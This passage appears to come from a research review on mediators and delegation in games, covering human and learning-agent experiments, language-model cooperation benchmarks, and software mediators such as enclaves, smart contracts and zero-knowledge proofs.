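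Players can also correlate their choices by talking. Duffy and Feltovich describe a 1998 experiment by Moreno and Wooders in which three players each pick heads or tails. Players 1 and 2 each win 1 if all three choices match and lose 1 otherwise, while player 3 has the opposite interest. Players 1 and 2 win a quarter of the time if all three toss separate coins, but half the time if those two can secretly agree on a side. Moreno and Wooders let subjects send private messages before playing, and the choices of players 1 and 2 became highly correlated.

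### Letting a device choose

Delegation should be able to achieve more than advice, but people may be reluctant to delegate. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash versus coarse correlation*, tested a device that chooses actions for players who commit to it beforehand. They used the earlier three-action game with the payoffs of 7 changed to 5. The only Nash equilibrium gives each player 3. The device selects outcomes with payoffs of 3 and 3, 5 and 2, or 2 and 5 with equal probability, so each player's expected payoff is 3.33 if both commit.

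In the main treatment, 48 subjects in Lancaster played 20 rounds, deciding in each whether to commit to letting the computer choose for them. If only one player in a pair committed, the computer drew that player's action at random from the device while the other chose freely. Both players committed in only 31 of 480 pairs, or 6.5%. Individual subjects committed about 22% of the time, and less often in later rounds. When neither player committed, the pair played the Nash equilibrium in 78% of cases.

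The subjects were not simply avoiding a gamble. Georgalos and colleagues offered other people a choice between £3 for certain and a lottery with equal chances of £2, £3 and £5. These people chose the lottery 71% of the time, and 66% of the time when their choice also determined a partner's payoff. The share of pairs in which both players committed rose to only 9.2% when partners stayed the same throughout, and stayed at 4.6% when the payoffs were changed.

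The risk of committing alone is a better explanation. If the other player refuses the device and plays their part of the Nash equilibrium, committing gives an expected payoff of 1.67, while refusing and playing the Nash action gives 3. If the other player commits, committing gives 3.33 and refusing gives 2.67. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if a player thinks the other will commit with probability at least 2/3. Only about 22% of subjects committed, so most were right to refuse.

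A better mediator could reduce this risk by playing the Nash action for anyone who delegates alone, as in the theorem by Tewolde and colleagues. A lone delegator would then get 3 against a player who refuses and plays the Nash action, so delegating would never be worse than playing that action oneself. Georgalos and colleagues did not test such a rule. Their result shows that people avoid a device that leaves them exposed, which gives little reason to expect them to avoid a mediator with this protection.

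Conditional commitments have worked better in experiments on public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay for them. Georgalos and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Reischmann and Oechssler of a mechanism for conditional contributions to a public good. The mechanism implements a coarse correlated outcome when players face the same problem repeatedly, and the experiments strongly supported it. Players commit themselves through the mechanism's rules, without a mediator that chooses freely among their actions.

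### Small stakes and a trusted computer

These experiments isolate obedience well because the experimenters can fix the payoffs, announce the exact odds and guarantee what the opponent will do. They can't show how people would behave when a mistake has serious consequences. In the experiment by Bone and colleagues, a crash cost each driver an average of 36 pence compared with any other outcome. The disadvantaged players in Istanbul often gave up one lira, worth less than half a US dollar, to avoid an unequal result, but they might have been less willing to give up a month's income.

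The subjects also had little reason to distrust the mediator. They could not inspect the computer's program, but took the experimenters' word that it used the announced probabilities. They might have followed its advice much less often if they had suspected that it favoured the other player. Even if they could have checked the program, they would have learned more about the advice but not whether the other player would follow it, which was the main source of doubt in Cason and Sharma's experiment.

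## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Few people in the Lancaster experiment let a device choose for them, probably because committing alone would have cost them money. Researchers have studied two kinds of software agents that face the same risk. Reinforcement-learning agents start with no information about the game and gradually choose more often the actions that have earned them more. Language models are given a description of the game and can work out what to do before their first move.

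### Learning agents and the cost of punishment

The theorems on delegation rely on the mediator's threat to punish players who don't delegate. In equilibrium everyone delegates, so the mediator never has to carry out the threat. But agents that are still learning experiment, so in a game with many players at least one is usually not delegating. The mediator then carries out the punishment, which can hurt the delegating players as well as its target.

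McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, proposed a mediator that doesn't punish. Each player submits an action and chooses whether to delegate. The mediator sees all the actions but can change only those of players who delegate. If at least two delegate, it picks the joint action for them that maximises their total payoff while giving each of them at least as much as the submitted actions would have. The mediator is named after the Pareto improvement, a change that helps some people and hurts nobody.

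If both companies in the data swap delegate and submit "defect", the mediator replaces defection with cooperation, which raises each company's payoff from 1 to 2. If one company submits "cooperate" instead, the mediator changes nothing, because any change would hurt the defector. Delegating with "defect" is therefore never worse than any other choice. In Chicken, if both drivers delegate and submit "dare", the mediator replaces the crash with mutual yielding, and a driver who does anything else gets at most 2 instead of 6. But it is still an equilibrium for one driver to dare without delegating and the other to yield.

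In any two-player game, delegating to this mediator is never worse than playing the same action alone. McAleer and colleagues also prove that a pure equilibrium where both players delegate has at least as high a total payoff as any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game. With three or more players, not delegating can be better, because a player may benefit from the others' cooperation without contributing.

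The experiments compared the Pareto mediator with a punishing mediator, which plays the best joint action if everyone delegates and otherwise minimises the total payoff of the players who did not. In random games with two players and two actions each, the punishing mediator could do just as well as the Pareto mediator. It did progressively worse as the number of players or actions grew, and in games with many actions very few agents delegated to it.

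The difference was also large in a simulation of restaurant bookings, with 300 restaurants that could each seat between 1 and 10 diners. The mediator predicted the diners' tastes from Yelp reviews. If a diner booked alone, the punishing mediator sent all its clients to that diner's restaurant, where most of them couldn't get a table. The Pareto mediator moved its clients to free tables that they liked at least as much as their own choice. When the predictions were accurate, it did almost as well as a central planner who assigned every table. When the diners had strong tastes that the reviews didn't reveal, it did much better than the planner, because diners could decline to use the mediator.

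McAleer and colleagues also tested a longer game called Cleanup, in which two agents collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a river. The agents could delegate only at the start, and their choice applied to the whole game. They learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, and earned much more than they did without it. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator, because an agent that tried it usually did so alone, and both agents then earned little. The researchers had trained the mediator's cooperative behaviour beforehand, so the agents only had to learn whether to use it.

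These results are evidence against a mediator that punishes as harshly as possible, but not against every threat. In Chicken, for example, the mediator can deter drivers from staying out of the mediation by daring only a quarter of the time. The Pareto mediator also needs more information than a minimal one, because it must observe everyone's actions and know the delegating players' payoffs.

### Training the mediator alongside the agents

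In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained the mediator at the same time as the agents instead of writing its rule in advance. Each agent learned only from its own rewards and could delegate to the mediator or act alone. The mediator received the sum of the delegating agents' rewards as its own reward and could learn different behaviour for each set of delegating agents.

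A mediator that simply maximises this sum, which they call naive, can drive agents away in two ways. It may sacrifice one delegating agent for the benefit of the rest, or it may cooperate so readily that agents gain by staying out. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two constraints. Let $V_i(S)$ be the total reward that agent $i$ can expect when the agents in $S$ delegate. For every agent $i$, the mediator should satisfy

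$$\mathbb{E}_{S \ni i}\big[V_i(S)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{S \ni i}\big[V_i(S \setminus \{i\})\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni i}\big[V_i(S \cup \{i\})\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni i}\big[V_i(S)\big]$$

The first constraint, incentive compatibility, requires that an agent who delegates does at least as well as it would by leaving. The second, encouragement, requires that an agent who stays out would do at least as well by joining. Both must hold on average over the possible sets $S$, because agents decide before they know who else will delegate.

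The training procedure turns the constraints into weights on the rewards. When the mediator chooses an action for a delegating agent $i$, it tries to maximise the long-run value of

$$\sum_{j \in S} r_j + \lambda_i r_i - \sum_{j \notin S} \mu_j r_j$$

where $r_j$ is agent $j$'s reward and the weights $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are positive. The weight $\lambda_i$ grows as long as agent $i$ would gain by leaving, so the mediator treats that agent better. The weight $\mu_j$ grows as long as agent $j$ gains by staying out, so the mediator cooperates less when $j$ is outside.

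A public goods game with three agents shows why the second constraint matters. Each agent can contribute 1 unit, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the agents. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. If only two do, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. The naive mediator contributes whenever two agents delegate, so the third gains more by staying out. If the mediator instead contributes with probability 3/4 for each of two delegating agents, the third's expected gain from staying out is $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac43 = 1$, the same as from joining. The constrained mediator learned a probability of 0.77 in training.

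The table shows average rewards, scaled to run from 0 to 1. On each turn of the ten-turn game, agents can contribute half of what they own, so early contributions compound.

| Public goods game | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 agents, one turn** | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| **10 agents, one turn** | 0.00 | <0.01 | 0.83 |
| **25 agents, one turn** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
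| **3 agents, ten turns, delegating turn by turn** | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| **3 agents, ten turns, delegating once for the whole game** | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The last two rows show that the mediator can achieve more when agents delegate for longer. A smaller experiment with a two-stage game shows why. Mutual cooperation gives player 1 a payoff of −1 in the first stage and 2 in the second, while mutual defection always gives 0. When player 1 could delegate each stage separately, it delegated the first stage only about 1% of the time. When it had to delegate both stages or neither, it delegated 99% of the time, because mutual cooperation in both stages gives it a total of 1.

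In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the naive mediator was good enough, because when only one player delegates, defecting serves that player and punishes the other. Both agents delegated at least 96% of the time. The mediator cooperated in 98% of cases when both delegated and in at most 1% when only one did.

The first constraint matters when the players' positions differ. Ivanov and colleagues added a third action for player 2 to a prisoner's dilemma, a sacrifice that gives 5 to player 1 and nothing to player 2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. The naive mediator usually chose the sacrifice, which has the highest total payoff, and player 2 almost never delegated. The constrained mediator chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40%, and both agents delegated at least 98% of the time. The total payoff was about 4.35, close to the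 theoretical maximum of 4.5 when player 2 must expect at least its threat point of 1.

The experiments test whether a mediator can learn to attract self-interested agents. Because the best joint behaviour is obvious in all these games, they do not show whether a mediator could also find good plans in a complicated environment.

### Language models that design their own mediator

Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation with other ways of supporting cooperation among language models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and replaced the names of the actions with neutral labels. Every combination of models, including copies of the same model, played each game three times under each mechanism, except in the tests of reputation, where partners varied. The models made more than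 50,000 decisions in total.

The benchmark uses four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are those of the data swap.
- **Public goods.** Three players each keep 1 point or contribute it. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally, so each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers get that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets their own price plus 2, and the other gets the cheaper price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other, until both charge 2.
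- **Trust game.** Player 1 decides whether to invest more money with player 2, who decides whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, each gets 10, and if neither does, each gets 4. Player 2 can also keep everything that player 1 invests, which pays 20 and leaves player 1 with nothing.

For mediation, the models proposed rules, voted on them and then decided whether to delegate, as in Theorem 1. Each rule specified one action for each possible number of delegating players, and the mediator played that action for all of them. The theory also allows mediators to randomise and to assign different actions to different players, which these mediators could not do.

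The contracts set a payment for each action, which a player who took that action either received from the other players or paid to them. The models proposed contracts and voted on them in the same way, and the winning contract took effect only if every player signed it. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw what had happened in the last three rounds.

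In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| **Public goods** | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| **Trust game** | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| **Average** | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
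| **Average after simulated selection** | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Tewolde and colleagues also paired models with changing partners and showed them each partner's past behaviour. This helped much less than the other mechanisms. The average payoff was 0.32 when models were shown only what their partner had done, and 0.23 when they were also shown the histories of their partner's earlier partners.

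The last row comes from a simulated population that starts with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, models that earn more gain a larger share. The models don't learn, but the population comes to consist of those that do well against each other. Mediation then reaches full cooperation, but contracts and repetition come so close that the result gives little reason to prefer one of the three over the others. When there is a mechanism, selection helps because it removes the models that use it badly, but without one, selection removes the few cooperators and makes everyone worse off.

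Most of the proposed mediators made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate and receive the cooperative payoff. The rate was 80–89% in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and about 22% lower in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of the latter games, as did Qwen's in the traveler's dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game. A few bad proposals do little damage when players can vote, because the players need only one good mediator among the proposals.

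The two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. Their average payoffs under mediation were 0.24 and 0.58, compared with 0.76 to 0.87 for the other four models. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its dominant choice but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

The stronger models delegated far more readily than the people in Lancaster, but unlike those people, they could write rules that protected a lone delegator. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasoning, and the most common reasons it found for choices under mediation were self-interest and equilibrium play.

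### Why contracts led at first

Contracts outperform mediation on average almost entirely because of the public goods game, where the gap is 0.40. In the other three games, the two mechanisms are within 0.05 of each other.

The public goods game has three players, and a mediator normally needs all of them to delegate. If each player is drawn at random from the six models, the chance that neither GPT-4o nor Qwen is among them is 44% with two players and 30% with three. The mediator's rule is also easier to get wrong. If it contributes for any two players who delegate, the third gets 2 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. Ivanov and colleagues trained their mediator to avoid this free-riding problem by contributing with some probability. The format of these proposals ruled out probabilities, so the mediator had to defect when only two players delegated.

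Contracts also need everyone's agreement, but the models accepted the winning contract more often than they delegated to the winning mediator. Once a good contract is in force, cooperating is the best action whatever the others do, so a model doesn't need to predict their actions. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts had this property. But in the traveler's dilemma and the trust game, no mediator of this kind can make delegating a dominant choice that leads to full cooperation.

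One drawback of contracts is that they can move points from one player to another. Gemini without reasoning earned an average of 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned from full cooperation alone, while Claude earned 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in this setting. Contracts also require the players to have something they can transfer.

### A market with repeated trade

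Contracts did much worse in the simulation from *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026). Eighteen agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3, trade three goods over 200 rounds. Each agent can produce only one of the goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return.

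The agents could always talk to each other, and they saw how their partners had behaved in earlier trades. From round 51, Ng and Shen added agents that always cheated, 16 of them by the end. Under mediation, the original agents chose a rule by vote and then decided for each trade whether to delegate. If both sides delegated, the mediator carried out the exchange and neither could cheat.

The table gives the average payoff of the honest agents, added up over the rounds.

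| Condition | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Mediation** | 359 | 1,556 |
| **Agents can change their trading partners** | 339 | 1,352 |
| **A regulator fines and suspends cheats** | 318 | 1,288 |
| **Communication only** | 318 | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | 271 | 1,130 |
| **Public reputation scores** | 283 | 1,105 |
| **Agents can file complaints for a fee** | 206 | 852 |
| **Agents can pay to punish others** | 189 | 685 |

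Mediation ended 29% above communication alone, and contracts ended 7% below it. Contracts were already behind before the first cheats arrived, so the cheats can't be the main reason contracts did worse. In a further test, Ng and Shen added language-model agents that tried to harm the others, and the mediated market lost some value but did not collapse.

Each number comes from a single run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The seven per cent difference could easily be due to chance. Mediation's lead is larger, but part of it may come from the prompt, which described delegating as the agents' strongest tool against defection. The prompt also included an example of a good rule, which was to carry out the trade if both sides delegate and cancel it if only one does. Tewolde and colleagues did not encourage their models in this way.

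"Contract" meant different things in the two studies. In CoopEval, the players agreed once on a schedule of payments for a single game. The simulator then made the payments automatically, so nobody could break the contract. In the market, agents had to propose, review, sign and carry out a new contract for each deal. Agents created 4,817 contracts, of which they rejected 723 and left 725 unanswered. Of the 3,330 that came due, they broke 708, or 21%. The penalty for breaking a contract was always 6, twice the value of one traded unit, so it might not have deterred agents from breaking large contracts.

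The settings also differed in what agents could achieve without a contract. In a single prisoner's dilemma, self-interested players defect, so almost all the gains from cooperation depend on a contract. In the market, agents met the same neighbours repeatedly and remembered who had cheated, and communication alone preserved most of the value. Contracts then mainly added work to trades that would have succeeded anyway. The number of trades fell from 12,563 with communication only to 2,717 with contracts. Payoffs fell much less, so the remaining trades were probably larger or more reliable.

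Delegating added only one step to a trade and carried no penalty. Agents used the mediator for 58% of their trades and made the rest directly, apparently without cheating. Ng and Shen suggest that having the mediator available discouraged cheating even in direct trades. But honest agents may also have learned when they could do without it.

### Programs instead of a mediator

Both studies compare mediation with payments and reputation, but neither lets the agents read each other's code. Tewolde and colleagues describe code-reading as a natural extension of their benchmark and cite *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), which studies language models in games where players submit programs for others to read. A direct comparison would have to test the same models on the same games with both mediation and code-reading. It would show whether the models more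 easily write programs that recognise other cooperative programs or agree on a mediator's rule.

### Following advice and acting at random

A mediator that only recommends actions needs more from the players than one that acts for them, because they have to follow the advice and keep it private. Correlated equilibrium can also describe play without any advice, and Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) apply a looser version of it to language models in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They allow each obedience inequality to fail by up to a chosen amount, which can vary by player and action. Many distributions usually satisfy the loosened inequalities, so the equilibrium model predicts the one closest to uniform.

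Zhao and colleagues fitted this model to 201,600 one-shot decisions by six versions of GPT-5 in two-by-two games that economists had earlier used with people. On the whole, it fitted play between the AI models better than a standard model in which players make noisy, independent choices. This is weak evidence about obedience because the AI models were choosing actions, not responding to a mediator's advice. The fitted model is also very flexible, since in a two-by-two game it has four adjustable parameters and the distribution it has to match has only three free probabilities.

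A direct test could repeat Cason and Sharma's human-subject experiment with language models. The experimenter would tell a model the device's probabilities, give it a private recommendation, and vary whether its opponent always follows its own recommendation. Testing secrecy would also require a way for the models to talk after receiving their recommendations.

Without a mediator, players may have to randomise for themselves, which is hard for language models. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. In their main task, four copies of a model each decided, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity, and the group did best if a third of them took part. Each prompt contained an irrelevant identifier, a long string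 of digits and letters.

When they reasoned before answering, all the models used the identifier to decide whether to take part. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini tended to treat it as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of its range. This works reasonably well if each copy has its own random identifier. But when all four copies saw the same one, they made the same choice in 91% of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 88% for Gemini, compared with the roughly 20% expected if they had chosen independently. Different identifiers could also cause trouble if they began with the same time stamp, because they then all fell in the lowest third, and more than 90% of the copies took part.

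Ezaki and colleagues didn't ask for a random choice in the original prompt. They then told the models to take part at random with probability 1/3, independently of the others. Groups with a shared identifier still agreed in 61% of cases for GPT-6 Sol and 69% for Gemini. Independent choices would have produced agreement in 18% and 40% of cases, respectively.

This could lower both players' payoffs in Chicken. If two copies of a model dare with the mixed equilibrium's probability of 1/3 but always make the same choice, they crash a third of the time instead of a ninth, and each one's expected payoff is 4 instead of 4.67. A shared identifier can also spoil a joint punishment if the punished player can read it.

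The models did much better when the prompt supplied a random number for each copy. In all 768 answers to the group task, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini took part exactly when their number was below 1/3. Supplying numbers also worked almost perfectly in a separate task, where models had to select cases at random for human review.

A mediator that randomly draws the action itself therefore removes a real difficulty, whether it then recommends the action or plays it. Tewolde and colleagues similarly avoided the difficulty by having the models state probabilities and the simulator draw the action. Their results show which strategies the models choose, but not whether the models could carry out a mixed strategy on their own.

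### Known payoffs and a guaranteed mediator

Most of the language-model evidence on delegation comes from CoopEval, whose models are at least one version older than the GPT, Claude and Gemini models that Ezaki and colleagues tested. CoopEval's stronger models used mediators well and its weakest did not, so newer models would probably delegate at least as reliably in the same games. CoopEval gives less reason to expect this in harder games. Its games have two or three players, so a complete mediator's rule has only two or three entries, and models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, which is simple and common in their training texts.

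The prompts also state what every outcome is worth to every player. Two companies that exchange data rarely know this. They may disagree about whether a swap is fair, and either may exaggerate the value of its own data. The restaurant simulation is a partial exception, because the mediator had only predictions of what the diners liked, but each diner could still tell whether the mediator's choices were worth accepting. An agent that can't value a data set until after the exchange has less information when it decides whether to delegate.

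In all these experiments, the simulator enforces the mediator's announced rule, so the agents need not consider whether the mediator favours the other side, leaks what they tell it or changes the rule after they delegate. Real mediators need some way to earn this trust, and a language model that delegates to a mediator whose rule is enforced might reasonably refuse one that only promises to be honest.

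## Mediators built as software: commitment, code inspection and leaks

In the simulations with language models, the simulator guaranteed that the mediator was honest. For a program to be the mediator of the theorems outside a simulation, four things must be true of it:

- It follows the rule it announced.
- It keeps its inputs and its random draws secret for as long as the rule requires.
- Nobody can swap it for another program after the players have checked it.
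- It controls the actions that players delegate to it.

A mediator that only recommends does not need the last of these. No existing technology provides all four on its own, as this table shows.

| | Follows its rule | Keeps secrets | Can't be swapped | Controls the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enclave** | If the hardware is secure | If the hardware is secure | Only partly | For data and keys inside it |
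| **Smart contract** | Yes | No | Yes | For assets on the blockchain |
| **Zero-knowledge proof** | Proves each result | Not from whoever makes the proof | Yes | No |
| **Language model** | Usually | Only with very restricted output | Needs an enclave or a trusted host | Needs one of the above |

### Enclaves

An enclave is a protected region of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an enclave can keep a cloud provider from seeing a computation and produce a signed attestation that it ran the code the customer wanted. Two companies could agree on a mediator's source code, have someone run it in an enclave, and check the attestation before sending any data.

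Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply this idea to an inventor with something to sell. The buyer won't pay before seeing the invention, and has no reason to pay afterwards. In their model, the invention is worth $\omega$ if the buyer invests in it and $\alpha_0\omega$ if the inventor keeps it, where $\alpha_0$ is at most 1. Without protection the inventor discloses nothing, so the inventor gets $\alpha_0\omega$ and the buyer gets nothing. With an enclave, they can proceed as follows:

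1. Each side chooses whether to delegate to an AI agent inside the enclave. If either refuses, they are back where they started.
2. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
3. The agents examine the invention together and bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything.

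The agents divide the gain from trade equally, which gives a price of $\theta\omega$ with $\theta = (1+\alpha_0)/2$. If an invention is worth 80 with investment and 40 without, the buyer pays 60 and keeps 20. If the buyer won't pay, the enclave can delete what the buyer's agent has learned, which would be impossible with a human negotiator.

Stephenson and colleagues state that full disclosure at this price is the unique equilibrium outcome if the enclave is secure enough. This holds once both sides have delegated, but both refusing to delegate is also an equilibrium, as with any mediator.

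The agents don't have to be perfect. A budget cap limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay by mistake, and the inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low. In one calculation, with values between 0 and 1 and $\theta = 0.6$, the buyer still gains on average until payment errors reach 0.6 with the cap, or 0.4 without it.

The weak point is the hardware. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes an attack on current Intel and AMD enclaves that needs control of the server's software, brief access to the machine and a device costing under \$200. Two months later, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two more attacks on AMD's enclaves. Both let a malicious host read protected data, and Mior also lets it forge attestations. XCA's *Mior* (2026) classifies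 Mior as a software-only attack. AMD has released or scheduled fixes, but researchers have repeatedly found new weaknesses.

All these attacks require control of the machine, so security depends on who runs it. If one of the two companies hosts the mediator, it has the means and a motive to break in. A cloud provider could also break in but usually has less to gain. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that several would have to collude to recover it. The secret is safe if each colluding provider's expected share of the secret's value is no larger than the expected penalty for getting caught. Enclaves that are good enough for a customer list may therefore be inadequate for a secret worth billions. Using several providers helps less if they all use the same kind of chip, because one flaw then affects them all.

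An attestation identifies the software, but a player also needs to know that their connection leads to the machine running it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker could silently redirect a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affects systems in use, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp data privately.

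A secure enclave helps only if the agents are willing to use it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models act for an inventor and measured how much of the invention they disclosed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average disclosure was 0.30 when the prompt described no enclave and 0.45 when it claimed there was one. A successful attestation raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed one lowered it to 0.09.

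A successful attestation had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o disclosed much less than it had after the bare claim. The experiment used no real enclave, so it shows only how the models responded to such evidence, and newer models may respond differently. The companies in the data swap could avoid the problem by checking the attestation with ordinary software before they let their agents delegate.

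### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls. Once a player has deployed the contract, it runs as written and is hard to replace. It can also hold and pay out money. But anyone can inspect its state at any time, as Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) point out in *Game theory on the blockchain*, so it can't give the drivers in Chicken private advice. Each would see what the other was told.

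A smart contract controls only what is on the blockchain. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) shows that contracts can support efficient outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the original game. It concentrates on investment problems, where players can deposit money in advance and the contract transfers it automatically. In the data swap, a contract could hold a deposit from each company but could not check whether a company had sent real data or random numbers. An enclave could check the data privately and then instruct the contract to pay.

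Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach model a contract as a move before the game that removes some of a player's later options. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) give a simple example in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* Player 2 chooses whether to give player 1 a coin, and player 1 then chooses whether to blow up the world. Without contracts, player 2 keeps the coin because player 1 wouldn't carry out a threat to blow up the world. If player 1 can first deploy a contract that blows up the world unless player 1 gets the coin, player 2 hands over the coin.

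This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. If both players have contracts, the leader's contract can also depend on the follower's, which makes it more powerful. In the data swap, suppose that contracts can randomise and that player 1 deploys this one first:

- If player 2 deploys a contract that always cooperates, cooperate with probability 0.51.
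- Otherwise, defect.

Player 2 expects 1.02 from complying and at most 1 from anything else, so a rational player 2 complies. Player 1 then expects $0.51 \cdot 2 + 0.49 \cdot 3 = 2.49$. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, but player 1 takes almost the whole gain.

Moving first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can always deploy a contract that commits them to nothing. Players may therefore race to deploy, and the outcome may depend on whose transaction the blockchain records first. Using programs that read each other avoids this race, because the players submit them simultaneously. Agreeing on a mediator doesn't necessarily avoid it, since one player could first deploy a contract that bars that player from delegating to any mediator with a fair rule.

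Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They compare two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until delivery. Only one is resilient. With the other, the seller can deploy a further contract that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that did arrive and lose their deposit.

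A designer can't always check for such problems. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that computing the equilibrium of a game with contracts is PSPACE-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient algorithm. The exception is a game with two contracts in which players see all earlier moves, where the computation takes time proportional to the number of positions times the number of possible endings.

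### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the mediator's program and then prove that each result came from that program and the players' encrypted inputs. Players would no longer have to trust a chip to know that the mediator had followed its rule. But the operator would still see the inputs and could sell them.

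A company could also use such a proof to show that its agent has some property without revealing the agent's code or weights. Stephenson and colleagues see two problems with this. First, the other side may not ask about the property that matters. In their example, a buyer who wants a forklift receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, but the product is an elephant. Second, a proof that an agent hands over its data in a thousand listed situations doesn't cover any other situation.

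The other problem is that the proven fact may itself be valuable. During the Second World War, a proof that someone had achieved a nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes even if it had revealed nothing about the method.

Proofs are also limited by the work needed to produce them, which grows with the size of the computation. The mediator's rule in the data swap is tiny, so proving that the mediator followed it would be easy. Proving that a large neural network produced a particular answer takes far more work.

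### A language model as the mediator

Enclaves, contracts and proofs all need a precisely written rule, but many disputes have no such rule. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a language model as the trusted third party. The players agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs and the permitted outputs. For example, two research groups could submit descriptions of their unpublished projects and learn only whether they are competing. A regulator could have a model search a company's systems for badly protected user data and receive only "YES" or "NO".

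The model must retain nothing between uses, and information must flow in and out only through agreed channels. The players also need a way to verify which model and prompt are running. Shumailov and colleagues expect enclaves to provide much of this. They note that there is no established standard for who should host the model, and suggest a neutral party that all participants trust. The language model replaces human judgement about the dispute, but the players still need to trust its host or hardware.

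The model must also get the answer right. In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether colourings of 1,000 random graphs gave connected points different colours. It was correct only 35% of the time, but it wrote correct code for the check more often. Current models are far more capable, but the result still suggests that when a question has a precise answer, it is sensible for the model to write a program that the players inspect and the enclave runs.

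Restricting the output matters because language models are bad at keeping secrets. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but another model shown two stories could identify the one written with a given secret up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When told to avoid everything related to the word, most models avoided it so heavily that the avoidance was detectable. Short jokes leaked nothing, largely because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was.

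*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) also finds that a model's ordinary outputs carry some information about a secret even when the model refuses to reveal it. A mediator that writes an explanation of its decision is therefore much less safe than one that can only choose between two fixed messages.

### A verdict on two programs

Suppose the companies in the data swap refuse to show each other their agents' code, but will show it to a mediator in an enclave. The mediator works as follows:

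1. Each company sends its program to the enclave in encrypted form.
2. The mediator checks whether each program would hand over its data on receiving the message "both pass".
3. If both would, the mediator announces "both pass". Otherwise it announces "not both".
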